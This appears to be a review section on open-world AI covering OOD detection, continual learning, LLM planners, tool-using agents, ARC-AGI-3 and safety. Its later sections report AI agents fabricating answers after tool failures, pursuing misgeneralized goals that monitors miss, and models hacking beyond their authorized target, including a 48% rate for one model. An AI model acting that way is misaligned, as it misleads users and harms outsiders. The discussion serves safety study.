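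Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, illustrates the weakness of relying on familiar features with an elephant that has wings. A network trained to recognize elephants would find all the familiar features, so it would label the animal an elephant and ignore the wings. Similarly, the smart-home classifier did not use the extra sensors, so its output did not change. The opposite error, treating a familiar object as new, occurs when something hides part of the object. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects but not the new ones, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance.

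Max logit scored between 0.73 and 0.88 on five image benchmarks, while a rival method that measures the distance from each class's typical features scored between 0.45 and 0.63. Training on more classes helped a great deal. In one experiment, adding 80 classes to the training data, none of them among the known classes or the new ones used in the test, raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Dietterich expects large pretrained models to help in a similar way, because they learn features from far more varied data.

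### What detectors achieve now

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better score would not be enough to solve the problem. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs has no reason to learn what distinguishes either from an airplane, and its uncertainty reflects only how hard it is to choose between its own labels. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A distance-based detector scored 0.537 because the network's features for dogs and cats largely overlapped. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for this kind of error, in which a model confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one.

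Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch. Recent detectors have nevertheless improved considerably, largely because they no longer rely on a classifier that has only learned the known classes. Many use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, which can measure how well an image $x$ matches any written label. A method called MCM compares the image only with the names of known classes. NegLabel adds thousands of "negative" labels, the names of unrelated things, and computes

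$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in \text{known}} e^{\,\text{sim}(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y \in \text{known} \,\cup\, \text{negative}} e^{\,\text{sim}(x,y)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the similarity between image and label, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the best matches dominate. If the image matches a negative label better than any known class, $S$ is low.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*. They prove that the text version of a class name is generally not the best reference point for images of that class. Their method starts with reference points taken from the text and adjusts them as unlabeled test images arrive, using only images with NegLabel scores above 0.95 or below 0.05.

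The table shows results with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the familiar ones. New images are "near" if they resemble these classes and "far" if they do not. The last two columns give the share of new images that each method accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Wrongly accepted, near | Wrongly accepted, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.601 | 0.848 | 79% | 69% |
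| NegLabel | 0.752 | 0.949 | 69% | 24% |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.858 | 0.977 | 53% | 13% |

Far images are now fairly easy, but the best of these methods still accepts more than half of the near ones. (The benchmarks differ from those of Dietterich and Guyer, so the scores are not directly comparable.)

"New" also has a weaker meaning here than it did for a classifier trained from scratch. CLIP's training data may have included many of the "new" objects, which are new only because they are not on the list of known classes. A detector can then succeed by recognizing them as something outside that list.

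Results are worse where pretraining helps less. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three CLIP-based detectors on an almond task that uses specialized industrial images. It found that CLIP did poorly both at classifying familiar images and at detecting new ones. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the similarity scores, which become unreliable when the data shift.

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask which concepts pretrained models fail to recognize. They tested 37 models on 560 unusual concepts, including recent inventions, fictional things and objects seen from odd viewpoints. To pass, a model had to score the match between an image and its concept above a threshold set on ordinary images. The best model recognized 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of a harder subset. Newer models were not reliably better. On the full set, models from 2024 averaged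 74.6% and those from 2025 averaged 72.5%.

The team chose the harder images partly because one CLIP model matched them poorly, so lower scores on those images are expected. The test also covers only models that score how well an image fits a phrase, so it is a poor guide to current conversational models, which can describe an unfamiliar object in words.

### Learning the new classes

Once a detector has flagged something new, a classifier still has to learn it without forgetting what it knew. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, prove that this depends on OOD detection. Suppose that a classifier learns cats and dogs first, and cars and trucks later, when most of the earlier data are gone. To label a new image $x$, it has to find both the right group and the right class within that group:

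$$P(\text{class } j \text{ in group } k \mid x) = P(\text{class } j \mid \text{group } k, x) \times P(\text{group } k \mid x)$$

Error here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so multiplying probabilities means adding errors. If the error within the group is at most $\epsilon$ and the error in choosing the group is at most $\delta$, the total is at most $\epsilon + \delta$.

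Choosing the group is closely related to OOD detection, because the cat-and-dog part has to reject cars and the car-and-truck part has to reject cats. Kim and colleagues show that a small error in either task makes a small error achievable in the other. Good classification within groups and good OOD detection are therefore sufficient for learning new classes over time. Both are also necessary, because any classifier that does well overall implicitly contains them. The proof extends to inputs that belong to no group learned so far.

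In one experiment, the classifier learned ten image classes in five pairs. Replacing a weak OOD method with a stronger one raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.912 and final accuracy from 62.6% to 87.8%. The stronger method also changed how the network learned its features, so better detection may not explain all of the gain in accuracy.

A second experiment avoided this problem by adjusting only the outputs of trained networks. The adjustment raised AUROC for some of the 13 learning methods tested and lowered it for others, and accuracy moved in the same direction as AUROC for 12 of the methods. The changes were mostly small, but they fit the theory well.

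Even with the theory, AUROC alone is not a good predictor of accuracy. Before the adjustment, two of the methods had almost the same AUROC, 0.780 and 0.777, but the first ended with 9% accuracy and the second with 41%. Kim and colleagues also assume that somebody provides labeled examples of each new class. They point out that a system generally can't obtain such examples without people, and that any detection errors would carry over into what it learns.

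### From a good score to recovery

An OOD score rates one input at a time, so a good detector can still be bad at noticing a lasting change. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images has a better-than-even chance of wrongly flagging at least one in any 14. An agent that reported a novelty at the first flag would almost always give a false report during the normal part of a SAIL-ON trial.

A weak detector can also do well if its scores are averaged over many inputs. Suppose its scores for familiar and changed inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and its AUROC is only 0.6. If the inputs are independent, averaging the scores over 100 of them raises the AUROC to about 0.99. OTACON's change-point detector uses the same effect. Real sensor readings are far from independent, though, so the gain in a home would be smaller.

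A high score is most useful where a system should respond to an unfamiliar input by stopping or handing over to a person. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) discusses detectors in this role. Engineers make safety claims for a defined set of operating conditions, and the detector has to show when the system has left those conditions.

The score leaves out most of what a system needs to keep working. It does not show whether a change is harmful, and an agent that reacted to every detectable change would have retrained for the smart home's extra sensors as readily as for its new resident. The score also does not supply the correct labels. The method of Hu and colleagues adapts without labels, but it only sharpens the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images. For a new category, Dietterich recommends collecting training data and retraining.

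## Later research, language-model agents and safety outside training conditions

In March 2022, while SAIL-ON was still running, more than fifty researchers and practitioners met at Stanford for a symposium on designing AI for open worlds, part of a series held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Adler, Crandall and colleagues reported on the series. Several SAIL-ON evaluation teams presented their testbeds, but the speakers from industry were more concerned with reliability. They said that a 5% failure rate, typical in research, is often unacceptable in a product. Someone from Google added that a system failing 0.01% of the time could fail tens of thousands of times a day. The industry speakers accepted that systems would sometimes fail, but wanted them to detect when failure was likely.

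The symposium's three chairs took up another of its themes in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024). They distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning, and argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that it gets better at handling adverse events by experiencing them, as the immune system does. SAIL-ON's trials could not measure this because the resets between trials kept agents from using their experience of one novelty to handle the next.

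In 2025, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a special issue on open-world AI. It included papers from three of SAIL-ON's agent teams and one of its evaluation teams, and outside work such as a model of transport networks that has to cope with epidemics and natural disasters. In their introduction, Holder and colleagues name no successor to SAIL-ON, although one of them managed the program. The two other programs they mention concern lifelong learning, in which a system keeps learning new tasks over time. Holder and colleagues expect large language models to become increasingly important for handling novelty. Two studies from 2026 tested this.

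### A robot planner with a language model

*Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning* (Lu, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planner. Three contributors to Goel and colleagues' neurosymbolic architecture also worked on it. The robot plans with a list of operators, each of which describes an action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. For example, the robot might normally make coffee with a pod it picks up from the table. If the pod is in a closed drawer instead, no sequence of known operators leads to coffee.

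Earlier methods had the robot explore until it happened to reach a state from which it could plan again. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) describes an earlier system from the same group that guided this exploration with a curiosity module. The new planner uses a language model to work out which operator is missing.

The planner gives the model the current state, the goal, the existing operators and some facts about the new object. The model proposes an operator such as "open drawer", and the planner keeps the most common of five proposals. The planner fills in the preconditions from the current state, and the model lists the effects in order, such as the gripper holding the handle and then the drawer being open. An ordinary search checks whether the goal can now be reached. If it can't, the planner asks the model for another operator, starting from other states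 it can already reach.

The robot has only a description of the action at this stage, so it has to learn the movement by reinforcement learning. Each effect becomes a sub-goal, and a second language model writes three candidate reward functions that score progress toward it, for example by how far the drawer's handle has moved from the cabinet. Training drops the worst candidate at regular intervals.

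Lu and colleagues ran the planner ten times on each of four simulated tasks. It found the missing operators in 37 of the 40 runs, and all three failures involved the drawer. Random exploration succeeded in only ten runs, all on the easiest task, where the robot could knock a lid off a pot by accident. The movements the robot then learned with the new method worked 89% to 100% of the time. Two methods with simpler rewards succeeded at most 58% of the time on the lid and at most 14% on the other tasks.

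This goes well beyond HYDRA, which could only adjust numbers that its designers had listed. However, Lu and colleagues assume that the robot can already detect and categorize the new object, and that its existing terms, such as "open" and "container", are enough to describe the missing action. They also chose everyday objects because a language model's training data probably cover them. The drawer was therefore new to the robot's planner but probably familiar to the language model, and the results don't show how the method would handle an object unfamiliar to both.

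Learning a movement for each sub-goal also took hundreds of thousands of simulated steps. A real robot would need an accurate simulation of its changed surroundings to practice in, and SAIL-ON's rules did not allow such offline practice.

### Agents whose tools change

Many language-model agents call software tools, for example to look up an address. Developers rename or replace these tools, and sometimes the tools fail. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, studied such changes in a sandbox of simple map queries and calculations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 6,050 examples and tested it on 880 others. The training methods were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and earns rewards for correct answers.

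The fine-tuned model relied heavily on tool names. It often called a tool with a familiar name even when the tool's new description prohibited its use. When a tool's reply redirected it to another tool, the model tended to continue as if the first call had worked. The model trained by reinforcement learning handled both changes better. Both models did badly when the researchers reversed the required order of two tools, even though the documentation stated the new order.

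The table shows how many points accuracy fell from its level on unchanged tasks. The last column gives the share of unsolvable tasks that the model correctly refused.

| Model | Familiar tool forbidden | Redirected to another tool | Tool order reversed | Refused when unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| After fine-tuning | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
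| Fine-tuned with disturbed examples | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

The first row may look better than it should because a model that is less accurate on the unchanged tasks has less accuracy to lose. The refusal rates do not have this problem, and they show that ordinary fine-tuning nearly eliminated refusals.

The last row shows Lv and colleagues' remedy, which replaces 30% of the training examples with disturbed ones. Some contain an unexpected reply followed by a correction, some a fatal error followed by a refusal, and some renamed tools. Training with only the correction examples reduced the drop from redirection to 3.2 points, but the model still refused just 1.7% of unsolvable tasks, so learning to recover from a fault evidently does not teach a model to recognize when it can't recover. Training with only the refusal examples raised refusals to 99.2% but left a drop of 36.5 points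 on redirection.

Lv and colleagues generated the disturbances without using the specific variations in the test, but the general kinds still overlap. Both the training examples and the test include redirections and fatal errors with no alternative tool. Reversed tool order has no direct counterpart in the training examples and shows the largest remaining drop. HYDRA's military trials had the same weakness.

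The study also leaves out much of what made SAIL-ON hard. The agent can often read what has changed in the documentation or the tools' replies, and it does not have to notice a lasting change over a series of tasks.

### Learning unfamiliar games

A 7-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do. The puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* provide better evidence. Each game shows a grid of colored cells and offers a few actions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, without being told either.

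The score for a level compares the number of actions the model took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on a level. Evaluators stop a model after about five times the baseline, so a completed level usually scores at least 4%. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% overall, so it must have left most levels unfinished.

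By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted setup also cost less to run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. By mid-November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That score also came from the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*.

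In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the difference in scores between the two setups therefore seems to come from memory, which matters a great deal when a player learns rules by trial and error.

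ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It also wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. HYDRA also planned with an explicit model, but people had written it in advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust this ability is.

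Frontier models can clearly learn unfamiliar games, but ARC-AGI-3 tests a different ability from the one SAIL-ON tested. An ARC-AGI-3 player gets a new game without instructions and knows there are rules to discover. A SAIL-ON agent has already mastered the task and has to notice that some of what it knows is no longer true, without raising false alarms before the change. ARC-AGI-3's later levels mostly build on the rules of earlier ones instead of breaking them, and nothing in a game changes until the player acts.

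A closer test would change a rule after a model had completed several levels, without changing how the game looks. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that a frontier model would learn the new rule quickly once it started looking for one, but they don't measure how long it would keep playing by the old rule.

Leaks are a concern for ARC-AGI-3, as they were for SAIL-ON. The Foundation believes developers' training data included puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended this. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' number-to-color code in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code. The Foundation keeps ARC-AGI-3's scored games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

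### Known and novel hazards

Dietterich explains why adaptability matters for safety. Engineers of a safety-critical system define its operating conditions, list the known hazards, add a safety margin around each one, and then optimize the design within those limits. Doing this for cost or weight tends to push the design toward the edge of what works. A small change in conditions can then cause a kind of failure the engineers had not listed. Dietterich calls such systems "robust yet fragile" because they withstand known hazards but remain vulnerable to novel ones.

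Monitoring the known safety conditions does not solve this problem. In one of Dietterich's examples, an automated car has to stay at least two meters away from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, the car records no violation, even though it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. To learn from this near miss, a system would have to work out what would have happened otherwise.

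A car's controller is part of a larger system that includes the driver, the safety monitor, the team that updates the software, and government regulators. In 2024, Dietterich said that only the people in such systems detect and compensate for novel disturbances. Dietterich wants AI to help by finding near misses, diagnosing novelties and suggesting repairs, and wants organizations to keep the whole design process "on standby" so that they can revise a system quickly. This is more cautious than SAIL-ON's aim of having agents adapt by themselves in real time. Holder and colleagues defend that aim by arguing that collecting data and retraining can take too long or be impossible.

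### Systems that change themselves

The opposing worry is that it is harder to show that a system is safe if it changes itself after deployment. A safety argument relies on tests and analysis of a particular version under stated conditions. If the system alters its own model or retrains itself, the old test results may not apply to the new version, and there may not be time to repeat the tests before it acts.

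The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance on "predetermined change control plans" lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices specify changes in advance, along with how they will test them. After the agency reviews the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. This works for foreseeable changes, such as retraining on data from more hospitals, but is much less useful for the novelties SAIL-ON studied, because nobody can write a specific plan for a change they have not thought of.

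SAIL-ON's own results give some reason for the worry. HYDRA raised false alarms in the military simulation before anything had changed. It also once repaired its model based on a wrong explanation, and the repair helped only by luck.

One compromise is to restrict what a system may change. HYDRA could change only a few variables, so its designers could in principle test it with every value they allowed, but the restriction also limited the novelties it could handle. A planner that can add new actions can handle more kinds of change, but its designers can test far fewer of its possible future versions.

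Language-model agents complicate this further because they can change their behavior without retraining. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote down rules during each game and played by them. Developers who freeze such a model's parameters may still not know which rules it will follow later in a task.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Many of SAIL-ON's methods would miss some failures under new conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the far right, often passing the coin. It avoided obstacles as skillfully as before but pursued the wrong goal. During training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward, so nothing had forced the agent to learn the difference.

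A monitor like HYDRA's, which compares predicted and observed states, could miss this. The game's physics has not changed, so an agent that runs to the right will observe roughly the states it predicted. An OOD detector might flag the coin's unusual position, but it would not show that the agent has the wrong goal. The clearest sign is that the agent collects fewer coins, which an observer would notice only by counting them.

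SAIL-ON's evaluators always had such a count, and OTACON had access to its running accuracy even before it reported a novelty. In ordinary use, the true score is often missing or delayed.

Lv and colleagues found something similar in their tool-using agents. When a necessary tool failed and there was no alternative, the model trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged the error and then made up an answer anyway. They attribute this to rewards designed on the assumption that every problem has a solution. Goal misgeneralization is one interpretation, and it fits well because giving an answer was always part of doing the task correctly in training, but no longer was when the tool broke. The researchers could count these failures because they had made the tasks unsolvable, but a user who received a plausible answer might not notice anything wrong.

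### When a simulated test is real

A false assumption can also come from a model's instructions. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that every system it can reach is simulated, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. The model finds evidence that the systems are real, gives it too little weight and breaks into one.

This hypothetical case arguably resembles a SAIL-ON novelty because the agent keeps acting on a false assumption built into the task. Better novelty detection might not be enough, because the model already has the evidence but gives more weight to its instructions. A monitor that tracked only task performance would probably not help either, because breaking into an outsider's system could look like progress on a hacking test, and the score does not count harm to outsiders.

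After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement on a hazard that OpenAI had already identified, but it is weaker evidence about novel hazards, because OpenAI designed the evaluation around a past incident and the people who wrote the test were not kept separate from the company that built the model.
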